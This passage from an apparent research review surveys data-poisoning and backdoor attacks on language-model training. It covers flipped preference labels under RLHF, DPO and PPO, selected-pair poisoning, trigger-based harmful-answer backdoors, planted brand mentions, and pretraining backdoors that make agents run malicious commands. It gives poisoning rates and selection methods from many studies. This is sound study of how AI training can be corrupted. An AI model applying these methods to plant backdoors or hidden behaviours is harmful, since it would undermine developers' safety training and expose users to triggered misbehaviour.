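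With DPO, an attacker doesn't have to get through a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested DPO on the same 42,537 pairs with three 7B models, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and poisoned pairs in the same way. They scored harm on 200 test prompts by the difference in clean reward between a model's answers without and with the trigger, and by GPT-4's rating of the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

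When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed a poisoning rate of 4% to 5%, about the same as PPO. The two methods also gave similar results when compared directly at 10%. To find pairs with more influence, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a DPO model on the clean data and ranked every pair by its DPO score, the amount by which the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one. They then flipped the pairs with the highest scores. In this attack, called selected poisoning, the attacker chooses the pairs once, before the poisoned training run starts.

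After five epochs, selected poisoning at 0.5% gave Llama 2 a GPT-4 rating of 3.42, almost the same as the 3.43 from random poisoning at 4%. Random poisoning at 0.5% gave only 2.26. The paper's headline figure of 0.5%, or 212 pairs, comes from this result. The other measure, the difference in clean reward, supports that figure less strongly. The table shows this difference after five epochs, where a higher value means more harmful answers to triggered prompts.

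| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Poisoning 212 selected pairs had a clear effect in all three models, while poisoning 212 random pairs had almost none. By this measure, the selected pairs still had less effect than 4% random poisoning in every model. Selected poisoning at 1%, about 425 pairs, came close to the 4% random result in Llama 2 and Gemma and went well beyond it in Mistral. On these figures, selecting the pairs cuts the number needed by a factor of about four, and by more in Mistral.

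Selection probably helps so much mainly because of the content of the selected pairs. A pair is likely to get a high score only if its two responses differ in ways the model learns easily, and flipping such a pair should push the model further. DPO also gives extra weight to flipped pairs with high scores, but this can at most double the effect of a flip, because the weight cannot exceed 1 and is already ½ for a pair on which the model has no preference.

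Selected poisoning is much harder for the attacker than random flipping because it requires the whole clean dataset and enough access to train a model on it. Pairs selected using one model also do not always transfer to another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of the pairs in their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried two more elaborate methods. Ranking pairs by how closely their gradients matched the average gradient beat random selection but not ranking by DPO score, and selecting pairs across different kinds of harmful prompts brought no improvement.

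The poisoning rate an attacker needs also depends on the developer's settings. Pathmanathan and colleagues varied $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty, in Llama 2 models poisoned at 4% and 5%. Lowering $\beta$ made the answers more harmful, because it let the model move further from where it started. Training for more epochs also made the answers more harmful, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs.

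### Attacks without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral 7B harmful for all users, with a default-behaviour attack. Flipping 25% of the pairs (roughly 10,600), selected by DPO score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% (roughly 21,300) at random. Even the attack with selected pairs had less effect than a backdoor attack with randomly chosen pairs, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call a rate of 25% impractical in the real world.

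If half of all labels are flipped at random, the honest and flipped labels balance out, and on average the dataset favours neither the safer response nor the more harmful one. Training on it would leave the model roughly as safe as it was before DPO. The 50% figure for random flipping therefore probably measures how much poison it takes to cancel safety training, and teaching the model to be harmful would take more.

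Two studies found that attackers with other goals needed far less poisoned data, although neither used an artificial trigger in its main experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2023 preprint) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce and for which commercial providers commonly charge more. The attacker could only flip labels. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness, and trained LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2, with a reward model and PPO.

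RankPoison considers only pairs in which the rejected response is the longer one. It keeps those whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping their preference labels does little harm to safety training, and then flips the pairs with the largest difference in length. At a poisoning rate of 5%, up to about 16,500 pairs, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73.1% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Flipping random pairs with a longer rejected response gave 57.1%. Two equally wordy models would each give the longer answer about 50% of the time.

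RankPoison failed at 1% and first worked at 3%, or about 9,900 pairs. Its effect shrank again above 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their filter, which kept only a quarter of the data, so higher rates left less room to pick the pairs with the largest difference in length. The attack also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random flipping. Selecting the pairs required a clean reward model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge would be hard for a real attacker to get. Kusaka and colleagues' later method might reduce the number of flips needed, so 3% may not be the lowest possible rate.

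Wang and colleagues also ran a backdoor version in which the trigger was a question containing the word "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers to 70.2% of questions with the trigger and 54.4% of those without it. This backdoor was much less selective than the ones Rando and Tramèr planted. Many clean pairs also contain the word "How", and they train the reward model in the opposite direction.

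The second study, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), gave its attacker more freedom, allowing it to add new pairs to a public dataset and write the responses. The attacker's goal was to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light when answering ordinary questions. A language model rewrote good answers so that they mentioned the target in the chosen tone, and the attacker labelled the rewritten answers as preferred. Some added pairs marked answers with the opposite tone as worse.

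Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two preference datasets. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs, or 1%, to Stanford Human Preferences, which has 349,000 pairs taken from votes on Reddit. They also added 2,000 to the 44,000 pairs in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. They report this second rate as 4.6% of the original dataset; it is 4.4% of the enlarged one. The researchers also included the attacker's answers in the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate good responses.

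The 3-billion-parameter reward model learned the pattern readily. It scored the attacker's answers above the original preferred answers in 88% of test comparisons on the Anthropic data, compared with 22% for clean reward models, and in 90% on the Reddit data, compared with 65%. The Reddit result is less striking because a clean reward model already tended to score the machine-written answers higher.

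Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter model, FLAN-T5 XXL, with best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the attacker's desired mention rose over the rounds and reached at least 10% by the end.

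By that rule, 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone succeeded. Positive mentions appeared in at least 95% of the final model's answers for all six targets on the Anthropic data and four of the six on the Reddit data, even when the question was unrelated to the target. Negative mentions were harder to induce, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3% of answers.

Training against the reward model amplified the poison in this experiment, whereas PPO weakened the backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's. One likely reason is that a poisoned reward model can reinforce an attack without a trigger on every prompt, but can reinforce a backdoor only on the few prompts that contain its trigger. The language model must also produce the answers the attacker wants before the reward model can pick them. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when the language model mentioned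 the target in the intended tone more than 5.3% of the time before best-of-N. When they used a clean reward model to re-rank the poisoned language model's answers, it chose few of the attacker's answers until these made up the majority.

Without a trigger, poisoning rates of 1% to 5% were enough in both studies, while making a model that gives everyone harmful answers took 25% or more. The attackers' goals explain much of the difference. In a dataset labelled for harmlessness, nearly every honest pair opposes an attacker who wants harmful answers. Few honest pairs bear on whether a model should bring up Coca-Cola, so that attacker has little to outweigh. Answer length falls in between. Wang and colleagues' clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and poisoning only had to raise this to 50.2%. One experiment with one model therefore supports the claim that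 attackers need far more poison without a trigger to undo safety training, but the claim doesn't hold for default-behaviour attacks in general.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies give conflicting evidence on Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that is triggered when a user makes a violent request in an angry tone, whatever the wording. They also tested a fixed trigger word for comparison. They poisoned either 1% or 10% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, about 425 or 4,250 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with human judges on 98.5% of a sample of 200.

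In Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO at a poisoning rate of 1%, the fixed-word attack produced harmful answers to 71.0% of triggered violent requests. Dutta and colleagues' own method did about as well on the angry phrases used in training (69.3%). On angry phrases not used in training, it reached 71.7%, against 47.8% for the fixed-word attack. PPO gave slightly lower figures. With the fixed word at the same rate, Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 62.5% of triggered requests and Llama 3.2 3B to 62.3%. Rando and Tramèr had found no working backdoor after PPO at that rate.

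Several differences make the two results hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues poisoned and tested only violent requests, which resembles the single-topic attack that Rando and Tramèr got to work at 3%. They also tuned the training settings on the fixed-word attack, which an attacker among the annotators couldn't do. Their main comparison lacks an unpoisoned model, and after PPO the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 22% to 25% of ordinary prompts without any trigger, so the poison may account for only part of the 62%. Raising the rate tenfold added just eight points in both PPO models. The rate clearly mattered in OPT-1.3B, a small older model trained with DPO, where the same increase took the fixed-word attack from 45.0% to 81.2%.

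The other study found DPO surprisingly hard to poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues consider an attacker who offers developers training data that improves their scores on a popular test but also contains a backdoor. When the developers trained two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, to imitate example answers, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned depending on the task, the models showed the attacker's chosen behaviour on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. When they used DPO on preference pairs instead, the rate never exceeded 30%.

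Wu and colleagues found that the DPO models had learned the poisoned preferences but only partly reflected them in responses to new prompts. They suggest this is because DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, while imitation training directly raises the probability of the attacker's answer. The result fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that a reward model can rank triggered responses incorrectly long before a language model writes harmful ones. It also means that a poisoning rate reported for DPO on one task doesn't carry over to another. Wu and colleagues cite *PoisonBench* by Fu and colleagues (2025) as an earlier demonstration that preference data can carry such attacks.

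### The measurements side by side

The table lists the poisoning rates at which the attacks worked. Pair counts are rounded, and those for PKU-SafeRLHF assume that the researchers trained on all 330,000 pairs.

| Study | Rate | Corrupted pairs | Trigger | Measured in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% random | 212 | Yes | Reward model | Accuracy on triggered pairs falls from 73% to 42.5% (7B) |
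| Rando and Tramèr | 5% random | 2,127 | Yes | Final policy, PPO | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
| Rando and Tramèr | 3%, one topic or two epochs | 1,276 | Yes | Final policy, PPO | Backdoor limited to the topic, or weaker |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 4% to 5% random | 1,700 to 2,130 | Yes | Final policy, DPO | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% to 1% selected | 212 to 425 | Yes | Final policy, DPO | Similar to 4% random, depending on model and measure |
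| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 25% selected or 50% random | 10,600 or 21,300 | None | Final policy, DPO | More harmful answers to all prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 3% selected (minimum) | 9,900 | None | Final policy, PPO | Longer answers than the clean model on most prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% selected | 16,500 | None | Final policy, PPO | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% added | 3,500 | None | Reward model and final policy, best-of-N | Chosen target appears in answers |
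| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 4.4% added | 2,000 | None | Reward model and final policy, best-of-N | Chosen target appears in answers |
| Dutta and colleagues | 1% | 425 | Yes | Final policy, DPO and PPO | Harmful answers to 62% of triggered requests after PPO, with a fixed word |

These figures come from a narrow set of experiments. None of the language models had more than 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models companies now train. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but a twofold difference in size is weak evidence about much larger models. Three of the six groups poisoned the same dataset, Anthropic's harmless-base. The success criteria range from a visible drop in clean reward to a 10% share of answers, so two attacks counted as successful may differ greatly in strength.

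Few of the researchers repeated their training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once and say so. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. Baumgärtner and colleagues report a spread, but it measures variation between targets, not between repeated runs on the same target.

The results suggest that chance matters. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' Llama 2 runs with random poisoning, the GPT-4 rating after five epochs was 3.43 at 4% poisoning and only 2.93 at 5%. At 3%, Rando and Tramèr's 7B and 13B reward models differed by almost nine points in accuracy on triggered pairs, although they were within three points at every other rate. With 2,200 test pairs, sampling error is only about one point, so the difference must come from model size or from chance in training, and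 one run of each isn't enough to tell which.

The minimum rates are also only as precise as the steps between the rates tested. Rando and Tramèr's threshold for PPO lies between 4% and 5%, and RankPoison's between 1% and 3%. For selected poisoning of DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues found no clear effect at 0.1% but a clear effect at 0.5%, so the smallest effective number is between about 43 and 212 pairs.

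## Do the two sets of figures measure the same thing?

An attacker can steer a two-armed UCB learner by corrupting at most 0.013% of a million rounds, while attackers in the language-model experiments had to corrupt between 0.5% and 50% of the preference pairs. These percentages are not directly comparable because the attackers had different goals, the researchers divided by different totals, and some of the language-model attacks would not count as successes in bandit theory.

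### Matching the goals

A bandit attack changes what the learner does by default. Once the attack on the news site succeeds, nearly every visitor sees article C without doing anything unusual. The closest counterpart in RLHF poisoning is a default-behaviour attack, because a backdoor does not change the answers ordinary users get.

The gap is wider between attacks with the same goal. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of 42,537 preference pairs, chosen for their influence, to make a model more harmful for everyone. Over 42,537 rounds, Jun and colleagues' theorem limits the corruption of a two-armed UCB learner to about 0.23%, about a hundred times less.

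The harmful-answers attack matches the bandit setting more closely than other default-behaviour attacks do, because honest feedback works against it. Real visitors click on article A more often than on article C, and honest annotators prefer the safer response. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker, who wanted the model to mention a company or group, faced little opposing feedback. In bandit terms, this attacker was promoting an arm that the learner knew little about.

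The gap also depends on the number of arms. With 20 arms, the limit for 42,537 rounds is 4.4%, about the rate random backdoor poisoning needed under PPO and DPO. A language model has far more than 20 possible answers to any prompt, although it doesn't learn about each one separately as UCB does.

### The data that bear on the attacker's goal

Backdoor attacks have a different goal from bandit attacks, but they concentrate the corruption in the same way. Rando and Tramèr flipped the label of every pair to which they added the trigger, and honest pairs never contained it, so all the evidence the reward model received about triggered prompts was false. Jun and colleagues' attacker likewise alters almost every reward that UCB sees from the better arm. The percentages are small because researchers divide by all the data, most of which concern clicks on article C in the bandit case and prompts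 without the trigger in the backdoor case.

| Attack | Corrupted items | Share of all data | Share of the data that bear on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with two arms, a million rounds (Jun and colleagues) | At most 125 rewards | 0.013% | Nearly all rewards from the better arm |
| Fake records that cut one arm's average from 0.8 to 0.4 (Zeng and colleagues) | 346 records | 0.03% | Half the records for that arm |
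| Backdoor in a reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 pairs | 0.5% | All pairs with the trigger |
| Backdoor that survives PPO (Rando and Tramèr) | 2,127 pairs | 5% | All pairs with the trigger |
| Harmful answers for everyone, DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 10,600 pairs | 25% | About 25% |

The first and third attacks in the table both corrupt nearly all the learner's data relevant to the attacker's goal. They differ in how many corrupted items it takes to make the learner behave as the attacker wants, but by that count the two fields are much closer than the percentages suggest. Part of the remaining difference comes from the size of each corruption. Zuo's attacker could keep UCB away from the better arm by corrupting one reward because it could change that reward by 20 to 30 times the normal noise, whereas a label flip can only swap one answer for the other. When Zeng and colleagues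 limited fake rewards to the valid range, the attacker in the table's example needed 346 fake rewards for a single arm, more than the 212 flipped pairs that pushed a reward model's accuracy below chance.

Those two numbers are close partly by chance. The 346 depends on the margin the attacker chooses, and 212 was the smallest number of pairs Rando and Tramèr tried. The tasks are also unequal, since the 346 records concern one arm with one average, while the 212 pairs taught the reward model a rule that it applied to about 2,200 conversations outside its training data.

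The line between relevant and irrelevant data is also less sharp for a neural network than it appears in the table. UCB keeps a separate average for each arm, so clicks on C don't change its estimate for A. A reward model has one set of weights for all prompts, so an honest pair in which the annotator preferred a refusal also raises the score of refusals on triggered prompts, until the model learns that the trigger is an exception. The poisoned pairs therefore have to teach an exception to a rule that tens of thousands of honest pairs support.

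Corruption becomes less effective when the trigger also appears in honest data, as it did when Wang and colleagues used the common word "How", because the false labels no longer make up nearly all the evidence about triggered prompts.

### What counts as success

Jun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the learner chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the rounds, including the early ones, when it has little data. Researchers who poison language models test the finished model on new prompts, and each group sets its own threshold for success. Baumgärtner and colleagues accepted a 10% share of answers. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 7B reward model still ranked 42.5% of triggered pairs correctly. By the bandit standard, an attack that got the learner to choose the target arm in only 57.5% of rounds would have failed. The result at a 5% poisoning rate is closer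 to that standard, because accuracy fell to 28%, almost the 27% that a complete reversal would produce.

Some backdoors do meet the bandit standard on triggered prompts. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can corrupt both the example answers that a model first learns to imitate and the preference pairs that come later. With clean example answers and 2% of the preference pairs (about 850) poisoned, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave harmful answers to all triggered test prompts after DPO.

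Their experiments also show how much a poisoning rate depends on its denominator. For the example answers, Sanderson and colleagues give the rate as a share of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90% before any preference training. Those 90 examples were 0.37% of the 24,500 that the model learned from at that stage. For preference training, the researchers give the rate as a share of all the pairs.

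The mismatch matters when Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks with the same total budget. In one test, the attacker poisoned either 1.5% of the DPO pairs, or 0.5% of the example answers and 1% of the pairs. They found that splitting the budget works better than using it all at one stage. But 0.5% of 4,500 examples is about 23, while 0.5% of 42,537 pairs is about 213. If they trained on all of harmless-base, the split attack used about 450 corrupted items and the DPO-only attack about 640, so the split attack worked better with fewer corrupted items, even though the percentages were equal.

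### Count or fraction

Even when goals and denominators match, the figures don't show how the required amount of corruption changes with the size of the dataset. Bandit theory predicts that it grows logarithmically, so the corrupted fraction falls as the dataset grows. In the fixed-dataset setting that Yang and colleagues analyse, $K$ flips shift an average over all $N$ pairs in proportion to $K/N$, so a given shift requires flipping the same fraction of pairs at any dataset size.

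Experiments at a single dataset size can't distinguish these predictions, because 5% of 42,537 pairs is about 2,127 pairs. The predictions differ as the dataset grows, and the table shows what each would mean for the PPO backdoor with ten times as many pairs (425,370).

| How the requirement grows | Pairs needed | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at a constant count | 2,127 | 0.5% |
| Grows with the logarithm of the dataset size | about 2,590 | 0.6% |
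| Stays at a constant fraction | 21,270 | 5% |

Most of the experiments on preference data varied the poisoning rate within one dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues used two datasets, one about eight times as large as the other, and poisoned the larger one at a lower rate. The datasets also differ in content, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size.

There are two reasons to expect an attack to require a constant fraction of the data. The first is that additional honest data counteract the poison. In a harmlessness dataset, every additional honest pair counteracts an attack meant to produce harmful answers for everyone, but hardly any of these pairs bear on what the model should do when it sees a secret trigger. The second is that the developer may train for a fixed number of steps regardless of dataset size, so the model sees fewer of the poisoned examples as the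 dataset grows. If the developer instead makes one full pass through the data, the model sees every poisoned example once, however many clean ones there are.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The largest test of the question comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the most efficient amount according to a common rule, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

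The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all, which is far more repetition than in the preference experiments. To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of text the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken text.

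The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The fraction fell more than twentyfold as the models grew, but the required number of documents stayed the same.

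In smaller experiments, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and the rate made little difference. It also made no difference whether training resumed after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text, and four fully poisoned batches gave a high success rate in each case.

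The number of poisoned examples needed varied somewhat, rising when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning finished models on example answers. One group of experiments taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the target behaviour was switching to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

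In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The data that grew a hundredfold were ordinary, harmless instructions, which have little bearing on whether the model should comply with a harmful request. The experiment shows that unrelated data don't dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't test what happens when an attacker faces a hundred times as many honest refusals.

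The required count also varied with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came after 10,000 clean ones, the attack took about 100 of them, and it took fewer after only 1,000 clean ones. When the poison came first, continued training on 100,000 clean examples removed the backdoor almost entirely. Clean data therefore do matter when the model sees them before or after the poison instead of mixed in with it.

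Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that predict attack success from the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size $n$. For fine-tuning, the best fits imply that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with $\log\log n$, even more slowly than the logarithm in bandit theory. Under the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hundredfold larger dataset requires about five more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this is better evidence of slow growth than of any particular formula. For pretraining, their formula didn't depend on dataset size.

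### Pretraining studies from 2026

Later work shows that 250 documents isn't a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more demanding behaviour, running a malicious command whenever a trigger appears, and have it survive all later training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. All the training after pretraining used clean data, and it included training on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

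At a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. A prompt counted if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, a far looser standard than a bandit attack has to meet. The rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so this trend concerns model size rather than the amount of clean data.

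Hu and colleagues then lowered the rate for the largest model, using the rare characters. At 0.0005% of the tokens, or 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% at 0.1% in the same series. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for gibberish, even though their largest dataset was more than twice the size. But the behaviour Hu and colleagues tested is harder to learn than gibberish, and their backdoor had to survive clean post-training, which the gibberish experiments didn't include. Each of these lower-rate results comes from a single training run, and the success rate was only 0.8% at twenty times the lowest poisoning rate. Because the corpus stayed at 100 billion tokens throughout, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

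A default-behaviour attack offers a rough check on that question. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to text favouring the attacker's choice than to the same text with the names swapped, and subtracted the rate for a clean model of the same size.

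Larger models had more training data, so the same number of poisoned tokens gives them a lower poisoning rate. The token counts in the table follow from the model sizes and rates.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift towards the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
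| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Similar counts of poisoned examples gave similar shifts, although the rates differed tenfold. At the same rate of 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.1 in the one with 709 million parameters. These results suggest the effect depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their fraction, even though a larger corpus of web text must also contain more genuine comparisons of Boeing and Airbus. However, the larger models may have learned the poison more readily, and Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the effects of model size and poison count.

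The planted preference mostly disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean examples. In the largest model, it shrank from 11–19 points to 2–3 points. They also estimated that a comment posted on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of entering a pretraining corpus, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to comment on about 190,000 pages.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how the poisoning rate affects a model's perplexity on clean text. This outcome reflects overall damage to the model, not whether a backdoor works, so the paper doesn't conflict with the finding that backdoors take a near-constant number of poisoned examples.

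### What carries over to preference data

Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, concluded that in PPO the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen. They found a weaker backdoor after two passes over data poisoned at 3% than after one pass at 5%. This doesn't contradict the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, because the model trained at 3% also saw fewer distinct poisoned pairs. Souly and colleagues point out that no earlier study of poisoned post-training data examined how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

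Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, did run such a test on human feedback. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the model's answers but can't write the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. They used no trigger and tried to make the model treat false financial news as true. On multiple-choice questions, the clean model picked the false claim 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, it did so 73% of the time. Across their combinations of clean and poisoned data, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings.

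They suggest that honest feedback on other subjects neither supports nor opposes the false claim, so adding more of it doesn't counteract the poison. This matches the pattern in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where the added data were also unrelated to the target.

The result holds for a limited measure of success. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering two choices, the model reverted to its original answers at the poisoning levels used in most runs. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, perhaps because the model already wrote such code sometimes. The attack was also much weaker under DPO, with a reported 11% on multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, compared with 51% to 65%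 under KTO, though they tried only one dataset size.

A constant count of poisoned pairs is therefore plausible for backdoors in DPO, because honest pairs don't contain the trigger, just as the clean data didn't in the pretraining experiments. But this is untested. Pathmanathan and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues all poisoned the same Anthropic data, so we can't tell from their different thresholds whether the count depends on dataset size.

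A fixed number of poisoned pairs might be enough for a reward model, but the language model also has to be trained on triggered prompts during PPO. If developers run PPO for a fixed number of steps on randomly drawn prompts, a constant number of poisoned prompts would appear less often when the dataset is larger. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had little effect after PPO if the example answers used in the earlier stage were clean, but that the attack worked once they also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the earlier stage, though they state that the attack works without this. A count of the poisoned examples needed for PPO would therefore have to cover both stages.

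We have a stronger reason to expect a constant fraction when the attacker wants harmful answers for everyone. An attacker who flips labels at random must flip more than half of them to reverse the dataset's overall preference, however large the dataset is. Choosing influential pairs lowered the figure to 25% in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment, but every honest pair added to the dataset would still counteract the attack. A bandit attacker has far less to counteract as the data grows, because UCB returns to the better arm so rarely that the number of rewards from it grows only logarithmically, and the attacker can alter each one as it arrives.

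## Does the reward model absorb small corruptions?

Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 poisoned pairs to push a reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts below chance, but about 2,127 before a language model trained with PPO wrote harmful answers. This gap might suggest that the reward model smooths out small amounts of poison, which could mean three things. Honest labels might outweigh the false ones. The reward model might fail to learn a false preference about one kind of prompt because it uses the same weights for all prompts. Or it might learn the poison well enough, but the signal might fade while the language model trains against it.

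### Averaging over contradictory labels

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, whose true rewards differ by 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share $p$ of 88% prefer the better response, and a reward model trained on enough of these labels recovers the gap of 2. If an attacker flips a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the share and the fitted gap become

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p),\qquad \text{gap}=\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

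| Labels flipped at random | Share preferring the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| 0.5% | 87.7% | 1.96 |
| 5% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 25% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |

Randomly flipping a small share of the labels shrinks the gap between the two responses slightly, but their order stays the same until half the labels are false. Rando and Tramèr suggested a similar explanation for why RLHF resisted their attack. Annotators often disagree about which response is less harmful, so a method that can handle honest disagreement may also handle poisoned labels.

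The table supports that idea for attacks without a trigger, where false labels mix with honest ones. The idea fits their own backdoor poorly because every label on a triggered prompt was false. A reward model that scored those prompts separately would fit a gap of −2 no matter how many honest pairs the rest of the dataset held. Tolerance of noisy labels should also protect the reward model first, since it trains on those labels, but the reward model was the part that failed at 212 pairs.

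Nor can averaging explain the difference between the two fields, because UCB averages as well and is still easy to steer.

### A defence that keeps honest data coming

Averaging protects a learner only while uncorrupted data keep arriving. Zuo (2020) bases a defence on this in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, the expanded version of the paper on attacking UCB. The learner usually picks the arm with the highest average, but in every round it picks each of the other arms with a fixed probability $\rho$, whereas ordinary ε-greedy explores less and less often.

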